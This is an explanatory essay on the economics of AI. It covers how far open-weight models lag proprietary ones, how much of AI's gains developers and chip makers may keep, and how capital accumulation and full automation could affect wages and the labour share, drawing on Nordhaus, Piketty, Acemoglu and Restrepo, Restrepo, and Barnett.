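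Proprietary AI models have a short lead over open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index of AI capabilities. Several leading releases were between two and six months behind at launch. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

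Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on training a model and open-weight models match it on benchmarks after three months. To recover that money before then, the developer must earn $1 billion a month above the cost of running the model. If the lead lasted a year, $250 million a month would be enough. Real developers have a little longer, because some customers are slow to switch and benchmarks don't measure everything they care about.

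Price comparisons suggest that the best models still command a premium. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model was three index points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much. Even Mozilla, which promotes open software, attributes the premium to closed models' ability to handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. A law firm might use a cheap open-weight model to sort documents and pay more for a closed model that can prepare a whole case. The newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern, in which the cost of a task falls dramatically once an open-weight model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

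Open-weight models put much less pressure on chip makers than on model developers. A company that downloads Kimi for free still has to pay for chips and electricity. If cheap models lead people to use more AI, demand for chips rises, and chip makers gain part of what model developers lose.

### How much innovators have kept in the past

Firms that use AI are unlikely to earn extra profits for long if rivals can rent the same tools, and most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no impact from AI. Some users, however, gain a lot while their supplier keeps its fee low. The Chinese shopping platform that Barwick and colleagues studied charges $14 a month for its AI tools and could probably charge much more, because sellers can't easily take their customers elsewhere.

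Historically, customers have received most of the gains from innovation. In 2004, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations over the postwar period. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that this estimate combines the share of the gain that innovators capture at first, which Nordhaus put at 7%, with the rate at which their profits fade as others copy their innovations.

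A simple formula shows how the two fit together. If an innovation saves the same amount every year for ever, then:

innovator's share = initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + rate at which profits fade)

The discount rate measures how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar today. With a discount rate of 9% and profits that fade by 20% a year, an innovator's initial 7% share of the gains becomes 7% × 9 ÷ 29, or about 2.2%, because the innovator's profits fade while customers keep the saving.

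The formula gives very different results for different parts of the AI supply chain. Suppose a model developer captures half of the gain at first, but open-weight models halve its profits every three months. It keeps about 1.6% of the total, less than Nordhaus's average. A chip maker that also starts with half, but whose profits fade by 20% a year, keeps almost 16%. An average for the whole economy can't show which of these cases will matter more.

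Nvidia's profits already look high by historical standards. At the current rate, its operating income is about $310 billion a year. If that were 7% of the gains from its chips, the gains would be about $4.4 trillion a year, more than 4% of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Gains that large are hard to believe when most firms report no impact from AI. Nvidia is probably capturing far more than 7%, and its customers are probably also paying now for gains that they expect later.

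The AI developers' valuations are easier to reconcile with a small share of the gains. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion and the $1.4 trillion that the Straits Times says Anthropic was seeking add up to $2.65 trillion. If that were 2.2% of the value of their innovations, the innovations would be worth about $120 trillion. At a discount rate of 9%, that equals roughly $11 trillion a year for ever, or about a tenth of world output. AI that could do most jobs could plausibly be worth that much. The developers' owners would then be extremely rich even though customers received almost 98% of the gains.

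High valuations are weak evidence that innovators will keep more of the gains, though. Nordhaus calculated that the rise of about $6 trillion in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would make sense if they could capture 90% of the gains from their innovations. That was far above the historical average, and many of those companies' share prices collapsed soon afterwards.

### Why AI markets might concentrate

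Nordhaus's average comes from an economy in which rivals could usually copy an innovation. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that copying may become harder in AI because of economies of scale, since training a model is expensive but serving another customer costs little. Suppose training costs $5 billion a year, each task costs $1 to run, and customers want 10 billion tasks a year. A single supplier can cover its costs at $1.50 a task, but two that each train a model and split the market need $2. If their models are identical and they undercut each other until the price reaches $1, neither recovers its training costs. One may eventually leave the market, and the survivor can then charge well above $1.50.

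AI suppliers also benefit from economies of scope, since a company can adapt one general model to law, medicine and programming instead of training a separate model for each. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip, meaning that one company gains a lead that rivals can't close. They also discuss vertical integration, in which a company owns several stages of the supply chain.

Vertical integration doesn't always create new rents. The sole robot supplier already takes the whole gain at $121,000, so it would gain nothing more by buying the factories that use its robots. It would benefit if the purchase kept out a future competitor. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. If Nvidia used the site to make those models run best on its own chips, customers would find it harder to switch to a rival's chips.

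So far, competition between developers has mostly increased. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, in September 2023, described a market led by a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4. By November 2024, sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. Elon Musk's xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of being founded. Korinek and Vipra describe competition as close to the case in which identical suppliers undercut each other until their prices only cover their running costs.

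Raschka's lags are better evidence of whether the market is tipping than low prices and heavy losses, which companies would accept if they expected to dominate the market later. If it were tipping, open-weight models should be falling further behind, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026, slightly less than the 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

That could change if companies stopped giving models away. Meta could afford to publish Llama because it earned its money from advertising. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta also had little hope of selling a model that trailed the leaders. Governments could also restrict open-weight models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

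New developers also face much higher costs than xAI did in 2023. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A newcomer may be able to copy a model in months, but it can't quickly build the data centres needed to serve millions of customers.

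## When does more capital raise wages, and when does it shift income to owners?

Companies' spending on robots and data centres adds to the economy's stock of capital. More capital usually raises wages, because better-equipped workers produce more, but most of the extra income may still go to owners. The split depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Wages can also fall if firms use machines for tasks that people used to do, rather than just adding more of the kinds of machines they already use.

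### What happens if capital grows tenfold

Economists often study the split with a constant-elasticity production function, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution stays the same however much capital there is:

output = A × [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, A the general level of technology, a the weight on capital and σ the elasticity. If σ is one, the formula becomes A × K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function.

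In a competitive market, each unit of capital earns its marginal product, which here is a × A^ρ × (output ÷ K)^(1−ρ). Multiplying this by K gives the total income of owners, and dividing by output gives the capital share:

capital share = a × K^ρ ÷ [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Capital then grows tenfold while labour and technology stay the same. If K and L both start at one, a is 0.4. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and capital's share of income falls from 40% to 0.04 ÷ 0.64, or about 6%. The table compares this with other elasticities.

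| Elasticity | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Capital share | Change in income per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | |
| 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 10 | 6% | −98% |
| 1 | 251 | 151 | 100 | 40% | −75% |
| 2 | 348 | 112 | 236 | 68% | −41% |
| Infinite | 460 | 60 | 400 | 87% | 0% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, capital and labour are gross complements. If capital grows tenfold, wages rise 2.4-fold and owners' total income falls to a quarter of what it was. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who own oases in a desert. If they all dig more wells, the price of water falls so far that their combined income shrinks, while everyone else gets cheaper water. In practice, savers would stop adding machines long before capital had grown tenfold, because the machines would no longer earn enough to pay for their own replacement.

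With an elasticity of two, capital and labour are gross substitutes. The return on each machine falls by 41%, but there are ten times as many machines, so owners' income rises almost sixfold. Wages still rise 1.9-fold. In the bottom row, where a machine can replace a worker perfectly, wages stay at 60. In this model, more capital never makes workers poorer, although they can end up with a small share of a much larger economy.

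### Piketty's argument

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Thomas Piketty argued that capital accumulation tends to widen inequality. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so they come to own more of the capital. If capital's share of income rises or holds steady, they receive a growing part of all income.

Piketty expected the capital share to rise as economic growth slowed. He relied on a formula for the long run:

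capital ÷ yearly income = saving rate ÷ growth rate

If a country saves 10% of its income after depreciation and grows by 2.5% a year, its capital will eventually be worth four years' income. If growth slows to 1.25%, its capital will eventually be worth eight years' income. If the return on capital stays at 5%, capital's share of income would double from 20% to 40%.

But the return falls as capital accumulates. Piketty estimated the elasticity at between 1.3 and 1.6. With an elasticity of 1.5, the return in this example falls to 3.1% and the capital share rises only to 25%. With an elasticity of 0.6, the return falls to 1.6% and the capital share to 13%. So Piketty's argument holds only if the elasticity is above one.

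Most economists thought the elasticity had been lower than that, for reasons Trammell and Patel summarise. Capital has grown enormously, but its share of income in developed countries has fluctuated between about 20% and 40%, which would be a coincidence if capital could easily replace labour. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests labour was the scarce input. Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work.

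Piketty also emphasised the gap between the return on capital and the growth rate, because a large gap lets old fortunes grow faster than the economy. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, calculates that slower growth would narrow this gap unless the elasticity were above three. He starts from a return of 7.5% and growth of 2.5%. If growth slowed to 2% and the elasticity were 1.5, the return would fall to about 6.5%, and the gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to about 4.5.

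A 2014 survey of prominent economists is weaker evidence against Piketty than it looks. Chicago Booth's *Piketty on Inequality* reports that only one member of the panel agreed that the gap between the return on capital and economic growth was the most powerful force behind rising American wealth inequality since the 1970s. Equitable Growth's *If not r > g, what's behind rising wealth inequality?* points out that Piketty would have disagreed too, because he attributes rising inequality in the United States mainly to very high pay at the top.

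Piketty and Gabriel Zucman also had a reason to expect a high elasticity. They thought it was probably well below one in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and rose later, because capital can take more forms in a diversified economy. The evidence so far doesn't support an elasticity far above one, but they were right that the elasticity can change.

### Estimates of the elasticity

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is hard to measure because technology changes at the same time as the amount of capital. If the capital share rises while firms add machines, the elasticity may be above one, or it may be below one and new technology may have raised the share. National totals for output, capital, labour and pay can't separate the two explanations without further assumptions.

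Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, 2020) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that the estimates differed mainly because of assumptions about technology. They estimated the long-run elasticity for the American economy at between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Correcting for two problems of method and for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results, lowered the average to 0.3.

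Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American factories in places with different wages. Local wages may themselves depend on the technology of local factories, so they used differences in wages that came from other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. They found an elasticity of about 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The second figure is higher because a rise in wages also shifts sales to factories that use more machines. A simple version of their formula is:

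overall elasticity = (1 − h) × elasticity within factories + h × elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand measures how readily customers switch between factories when prices change, and h measures how much factories differ in their use of machines. It is zero if they all use the same mix of machines and workers, and one if some use only machines and the rest only workers. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.4 within factories and the elasticity of demand is four. If h is 0.05, the overall elasticity of substitution is 0.58. If h is one, it is four, even though no factory has replaced any workers. Competition between firms run by people and firms run by machines could therefore produce a much higher elasticity of substitution than economists have measured in industries where every firm needs both workers and machines.

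The best-known evidence for an elasticity above one comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014). They found that the labour share had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s and attributed about half of the fall to cheaper investment goods such as computers. The labour share fell most in the countries and industries where the prices of these goods fell fastest, which implied an elasticity of 1.25. But Glover and Short (2019) used the same data with a different method and estimated an elasticity near or below one.

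The next table uses each estimate to repeat the earlier calculation, in which capital grows tenfold from an initial capital share of 40%.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Capital share after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45–0.87 | 4–32% |
| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | 6–20% |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.25 | 51% |
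| Piketty | 1.3–1.6 | 53–61% |

Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, so capital accumulation alone probably doesn't explain why labour shares have fallen. Oberfield and Raval reach that conclusion for American manufacturing. They estimate that changes in technology would have cut its labour share by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, but that the rising cost of labour relative to capital offset part of that fall.

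None of these studies measured what happens when a machine can do a person's whole job. A second lathe is of little use to a factory with one operator, but a firm could add AI agents that prepare accounts on their own without hiring more accountants. The estimates are good evidence about the kinds of capital firms used before 2020, but they can't rule out a much higher elasticity for AI.

### Housing and depreciation

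A rise in the capital share may have nothing to do with machines. Rognlie studied the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010, subtracting depreciation from both total income and capital income. Capital income from housing rose from roughly 3% of total income to 9%, while capital income from the rest of the private sector fell from 23% to 20%. Rognlie attributes much of the rise in housing income to scarce land and more expensive construction. If a house becomes more valuable because the city won't allow others nearby, capital income rises even though no one has added any capital.

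Depreciation also makes it harder for owners to gain from accumulation. The $50,000 delivery robot loses a quarter of its value each year, so it has to earn 33% of its price annually to give its owner an 8% return. If firms buy more robots and its earnings drop to 29%, a fall of about an eighth, the owner's return halves to 4%.

Rognlie gives a formula for this effect:

net elasticity = gross elasticity × net capital share ÷ gross capital share

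Gross figures are measured before depreciation and net figures after it. Rognlie calculates that the net elasticity for the American economy in 2013 was about 74% of the gross elasticity. Applying this ratio to 31 earlier sources, he finds that only two imply a net elasticity above one, which Piketty's argument requires. Karabarbounis and Neiman's argument requires only a gross elasticity above one, which five of the sources support.

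Robots and AI chips lose value much faster than buildings, so the difference would be larger for them. If all capital consisted of delivery robots like this one and the gross capital share were 40%, the net share would be only about 14%. A gross elasticity of two would then mean a net elasticity of 0.7. More robots would raise owners' share of gross output but reduce their share of the output left after replacing worn-out machines.

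Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Trends in Factor Shares*, reply that in most countries, although not in the United States, the labour share has fallen by similar amounts whether or not depreciation is subtracted from income. They also accept that cheaper equipment explains only part of the decline. If it were the only cause, payments for the use of capital would have risen more than they did, so higher markups and profits must have contributed too.

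### Why automating a task is different from adding machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, argue that the elasticity misses what is distinctive about automation. They divide production into tasks that machines can do and tasks that need people. Firms can add or improve machines in tasks that machines already do, or they can use machines for a task that people did before. Only the second counts as automation in their model.

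Suppose production consists of ten tasks and each accounts for a tenth of total spending. Machines do four and people do six, so the labour share is 60%. A machine and a worker are equally productive at any task they can both do. If the number of machines doubles but they still do the same four tasks, output rises by 32%. The labour share stays at 60%, so wages also rise by 32%.

Now suppose machines learn to do a fifth task, so the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. For wages to rise, output has to grow by more than 20%, because 50% of 120 equals 60% of 100. Whether it grows that much depends on how plentiful machines are.

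| Machines per worker | Change in output | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2% | −15% |
| 3 | +14% | −5% |
| 10 | +28% | +7% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two effects. The displacement effect lowers wages, because people who have lost one task compete for work in the others. The productivity effect raises wages, because cheaper production increases output and with it the demand for the tasks people still do. In the top row, machines are so scarce that once firms also use them for the fifth task, renting one costs as much as hiring a worker, and production becomes hardly any cheaper. In the bottom row, machines are so plentiful that renting one costs only a tenth as much as hiring a worker, and the saving is large enough to raise wages.

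The machines that harm workers most are therefore often the mediocre ones, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies. A robot that costs $44,000 a year and replaces a worker paid $45,000 eliminates a job but makes the product only about 2% cheaper. A robot that costs $5,000 a year eliminates the same job, but customers save much more and can spend the money on other things that people make.

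Automation can lower wages without unusual assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo give an example with an elasticity of 0.7, in which machines and people are equally productive at every task. In this example, automation cuts wages if the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, and the American stock is worth about three years. Because equal productivity is a simplification, the example shows only that wages could fall at realistic levels of capital.

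The harm to wages may be temporary. In the top row of the table, automation raises the income from each machine by 28%, which encourages savers to finance more machines. Once the number of machines has grown by 38%, wages return to their original level. If savers keep investing until machines earn no more than before, wages end up 8% above that level. This could take many years, and a shortage of land or power could stop it early. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the same mechanism to argue against Piketty. They argue that a falling labour share and rapid capital accumulation can occur together because automation causes both, and that the accumulation then reduces the fall in wages.

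New tasks can also raise wages. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo find that creating tasks in which people have an advantage has the opposite effects to automation. In the ten-task example, suppose one of the machines' tasks becomes obsolete and a new task that needs people replaces it. Machines then do four of the ten tasks again, and the labour share returns to 60%. The labour share can stay steady for a long time if new tasks appear as quickly as machines take over old ones. But if AI could learn each new task as soon as it appeared, new tasks would no longer protect workers.

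### A 2026 estimate for AI

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) estimates how more AI capital would affect wages. Its model combines labour, AI capital, and physical capital such as buildings. The elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour is two, and physical capital accounts for 33% of production costs. If AI capital grows by 10% while hours worked and physical capital stay the same, output rises by 1.38%, wages rise by 0.35%, and the labour share falls by 1.03%, from about 53% to 52.6%.

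The wage figure is again the difference between the 1.38% gain in output per worker, which raises wages, and the 1.03% fall in the labour share, which lowers them. In this model the labour share falls whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above one, but wages fall only when it is above about three. At an elasticity of four, 10% more AI capital would cut wages by roughly 0.16%.

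Wages can fall even when machines don't take over any new tasks, if a third input, such as buildings and equipment, is in fixed supply. If AI is a close substitute for workers, adding more of it is like adding workers without adding buildings or equipment, so each worker has less to work with. More capital is certain to raise wages only when there are just two inputs, or when the other inputs can grow too.

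Yango calls an elasticity above three implausible because estimates for capital as a whole are much lower. That is weak evidence, since the paper also says that direct estimates for labour and AI are scarce. The calibration gives AI capital almost 14% of the cost of production, while Nvidia's current sales of about $460 billion a year are less than 0.5% of world output, so 10% more AI would have a much smaller effect today than in the model. But AI capital is growing much faster than 10% a year. In Yango's model, a tenfold increase would raise wages by about 13% and cut the labour share from 53% to 37%.

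### Can a lower labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik prove a more general result about the two effects. They assume a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. They also treat the labour share as a feature of the technology that firms use, and automation lowers it. Automation then raises the average wage only if output per worker grows enough to make up for the smaller share. With constant returns, output per worker depends only on the technology and the amount of capital per worker. For any given amount of capital per worker, there is therefore a labour share at which wages are highest. More automation raises wages when the labour share is above that level and cuts them when it is just below.

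In the ten-task example, the labour share at which wages peak falls as the number of machines per worker rises. It is 78% with one machine per worker, 62% with three, and 46% with ten. An economy with few machines that automates half of its tasks therefore pays workers less than it would with less automation, while one with many machines could raise wages by automating more than half.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and in the eleven other industrial countries they studied. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the labour share would raise wages by about 2.4%. In the other countries, the labour share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this slowed wage growth by about 6%.

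These estimates are less reliable than the proof. The production function behind them contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the unit of measurement. If capital is $200 per hour, the logarithm is 5.3, but in thousands of dollars the same capital is 0.2 and the logarithm is −1.6. A change of units could therefore change the estimated effect of the labour share on wages. The proof doesn't have this problem, but it can't show which side of the peak a real economy is on.

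## What would workers earn if machines could do every job?

In the ten-task example, wages can recover after automation because some tasks still need people. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* works out what people would earn if machines could do every task. They would still earn wages, and on average higher ones than before AI. But wages would no longer keep up with output, so almost all income would eventually go to the owners of machines.

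### The two premises

Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will keep growing without limit.

"Every kind of work" includes jobs that seem to need a human touch, such as therapy. Restrepo argues that even if a machine lacks something a good therapist has, enough compute could make up for it, for instance with a system that knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. In *Discussion*, their response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works for sport, where human struggle is part of what fans pay for. They also point out that most of the model's results hold even if machines can't do every kind of work, as long as they can do enough kinds for output to grow without limit.

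Restrepo relies on history for the growth of compute. The world's computing capacity rose from about 10^15 operations per second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007, and he cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 in the very long run.

### Why machines end up doing all essential work

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Unless the economy does more and more of it, either output stops growing or the work becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include food and energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work is useful, but output can grow forever without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

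Suppose an economy of 100 workers needs deliveries and repairs, both of them bottlenecks. If we measure each in worker-years:

output = $40,000 × √(deliveries × repairs)

Without machines, 50 people do deliveries and 50 do repairs, output is $2 million and everyone earns $20,000. Now suppose a machine needs one unit of compute to match a worker at deliveries and four units to match a worker at repairs.

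While compute is scarce, the best arrangement is for machines to make the deliveries and people to do the repairs, in line with comparative advantage. But with 4,000 units of compute, this arrangement would produce 4,000 worker-years of deliveries and only 100 of repairs. One more worker-year of repairs would be worth about $126,000, while the four units of compute needed for it would earn only about $12,600 in deliveries. Firms would therefore move machines into repairs until output had risen from $25 million to $44 million.

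Restrepo's proof follows the same logic. If machines do a growing amount of some work while people do a fixed amount of the rest, the economy becomes increasingly lopsided. Machines then start doing any bottleneck work that only people had done. People may still do some of it, but only supplementary work can remain exclusively human.

### The ceiling on wages

Once machines do some of both jobs, every person who does repairs frees four units of compute for something else. The 100 workers are then worth the same as 400 units of compute, and output becomes a simple sum:

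output = $10,000 × (compute + 4 × workers)

Each extra unit of compute adds $10,000, and a worker does the work of four units, so each worker adds $40,000. No firm will pay a worker more than that, because it could rent four units of compute for the same amount.

| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $20,000 | 100% |
| 100 | $4 million | $20,000 | 50% |
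| 200 | $5.7 million | $28,000 | 50% |
| 400 | $8 million | $40,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | $44 million | $40,000 | 9% |
| 400,000 | $4 billion | $40,000 | 0.1% |

Between 100 and 400 units of compute, machines make all the deliveries and people do all the repairs. More deliveries make repairs more valuable, so wages rise. Above 400 units, machines also do repairs, and extra compute no longer raises wages.

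The ceiling also applies to jobs that people still do. Suppose replicating a musician takes five units of compute. In this model, people keep working as musicians only while they earn less than $50,000, because above that machines would be less expensive. A job can therefore be safe from machines and still offer no prospect of rising pay.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance at about 13-fold a year since 2023. Such a fall lowers the ceiling on wages only if AI improves faster at the work people do than at other work. If deliveries and repairs both came to need half as much compute, each unit of compute would add $20,000 to output instead of $10,000. A repair worker would replace two units instead of four, so the wage would still be $40,000. If only repairs needed half as much, the wage would drop to about $28,000.

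In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell responds similarly to the worry that no one will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do with a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that if a kilowatt-hour can do that much, it is worth a lot, and power companies will charge accordingly. The argument depends on constant returns to scale.

The ceiling can also rise. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets AI do scientific research, which makes both people and machines more productive. If compute grows by 10% a year and technology improves by 5%, wages grow by 5% a year and output by about 15%, so workers get richer but the labour share still tends to zero.

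### How small the labour share could become

Restrepo measures workers and machines in the same unit, operations per second. This gives an upper limit:

labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute)

He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the upper figure, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10^27 operations per second, so the labour share can be no more than one half once machines also reach that total.

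| Machine compute (operations per second) | Upper limit on the labour share |
|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^22 | 99.9998% |
| 8 × 10^27 | 50% |
| 8 × 10^28 | 9% |
| 8 × 10^29 | 1% |
| 10^54 | Practically zero |

The top row is roughly where the world stood at the start of 2026, so the limit has no effect yet. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) measures the total in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew that fast, it would reach 8 × 10^27 operations per second around 2040. With the lower estimate for the brain, the halfway point would come around 2035.

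I wouldn't put much weight on either date.

Chips equivalent to 15 million H100s already need over 10 gigawatts of power. Half a million times as many would need more than a thousand times the world's current electricity supply, unless chips became far more efficient. Thompson and colleagues doubt that chips will improve fast enough. Annual gains in microprocessors' performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

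An AI system may also need fewer operations than a brain. Epoch AI estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. If replacing a person took a frontier agent, 171 million of them would lower the limit only to 98%, but if an agent on an efficient open model were enough, 8 billion of them would lower it to 50%.

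Thompson and colleagues add that people may stay cheaper than machines for a long time. They cite a computer vision study which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has been falling much faster than that, but a firm also has to pay to install a system and adapt it to the job.

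### Why average wages could still rise

In the delivery and repair economy, wages double from $20,000 to $40,000. Restrepo proves that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages can't end up lower than they were before AI.

If a small group of workers set up a zone without AI and worked exactly as people did before, constant returns to scale would let each of them produce as much as the average worker used to earn. The rest of the economy would lose the output they had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If the zone produced more than that, the move would raise total output, but competitive markets already arrange work so that no such move can. Average wages in the AI economy must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

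Thompson and colleagues object that this compares full automation with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. Suppose, for example, that the economy has 4,000 units of compute, but no one has worked out how to automate repairs. Repair workers then earn about $126,000, because only they can do an essential job. When someone finds the missing algorithm, their pay falls by more than two-thirds to $40,000, which is still twice what they earned before AI.

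Restrepo's model allows for falling wages. If a lack of algorithms holds automation back, wages can jump up or down, and each group's pay drops when machines become able to do the last of its tasks. If a lack of compute holds it back, the change is gradual. A group's pay may dip while machines take over its easier tasks, but total wages rise throughout. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek expects something closer to the sudden change, in which wages rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse.

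In late 2026, demand for AI chips exceeds supply, which should slow the automation of office work that AI can already do. Much physical work can't be automated until robots and software improve, so the workers who do it may face a sharper drop in wages later.

### When wages would fall below their old level

The zone without AI wouldn't protect wages if its workers also needed land, energy or minerals, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his argument on this problem. A simple version of his model is:

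output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

Suppose machines that can do any job raise the effective number of workers tenfold, and capital also grows tenfold. Land stays fixed, so output rises only 7.9-fold and wages fall by 21%. After a thousandfold increase of both, wages would be half their original level. If capital didn't grow at all, a tenfold increase in effective workers would cut wages by 60%. Barnett thinks something like this could happen in the short run, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be very hard.

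Better technology could offset the fall in wages. In this example, a 26% improvement cancels the effect of a tenfold increase in labour and capital. Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is hard to reconcile with physical limits. Once technology stops improving, adding more machines lowers wages.

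In an economy that depends on human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks until pay recovers. If machines can replace those workers, a smaller workforce no longer forces wages back up. Machines can also make food more expensive by competing for land. Suppose it takes a quarter of a hectare to feed one person, and data centre operators will pay $200,000 a year for a hectare. Food for one person then costs at least $50,000 a year, which is more than the repair worker's $40,000 wage. Like Freeman's berry-picker, the repair worker would still have a job but couldn't afford enough to eat.

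Barnett puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are guesses, and the model can't produce them. They also cover only wages. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, whose company works on automating jobs, make the same prediction about wages in *Life after work* (2025), but they also forecast that most people will be much better off because they will have income from investments and other sources.

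Restrepo accepts that fixed resources could lower wages, but argues that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. In the example, if output was originally 100, the tenfold increase lowers wages from 60 to 48 but raises landowners' income from 10 to 79, so the total rises from 70 to 127. A worker who owns a fair share of the land gains, while one who rents a home loses through both lower pay and higher rent.

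Trammell considers fixed resources a weak force for now because only a small share of income pays for them. But if land is hard to replace, its share of income will grow as it becomes scarcer relative to everything else.

His post also explains how the effect on wages depends on returns to scale and on how closely machines can replace people. He assumes that all capital is alike and that technology doesn't otherwise make workers more productive.

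| If labour and capital both double, output... | Machines are good but imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Wages can fall even when no resource is in fixed supply, because firms may invest in robots instead of equipment for workers. Suppose each worker uses $100,000 of equipment, capital receives 40% of income, and a robot that perfectly replaces a worker costs $50,000. If robots and equipment wear out equally fast, Trammell's formula implies that firms will shift money into robots until each worker or robot has only about $33,000 of equipment. Wages then fall by 36%. If the robot costs $300,000, firms will first add equipment until each worker has $200,000 of it, which raises wages by 32%, and only then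 build robots.

The same competition can hurt workers even when machines are imperfect substitutes. Suppose some factories run without people, while capital and labour matter equally in the rest. In Trammell's model, doubling the productivity of the unstaffed factories draws away three-quarters of the equipment that workers use and halves their wages. If technology that helps workers improves just as fast, wages rise instead. Which kind of technology advances faster may therefore matter more than whether full automation is possible.

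### Can automation pay for itself?

Someone has to finance all these machines, and part of the money comes from workers' savings. If automation cut wages quickly enough, it could use up the savings that further automation depends on. Edhan and Hellman study when that brake disappears. They call the turning point "breakaway", and it occurs when:

saving from capital and AI income ≥ cost of maintaining the machines and automating further

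Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 40 goes to owners of ordinary capital, 15 to owners of AI and 45 to workers. Owners save 30% of their income and workers 10%, so owners save 16.5 and workers 4.5. If continued automation costs 20 a year, some of that money has to come from workers' savings.

Now suppose AI takes over more tasks and its share of income doubles to 30%, but it does them badly and output falls to 97. Owners save 20.4, which is enough to pay for automation without anyone else's savings. The economy has reached breakaway even though it produces less, because income has moved to people who save more of it to buy machines.

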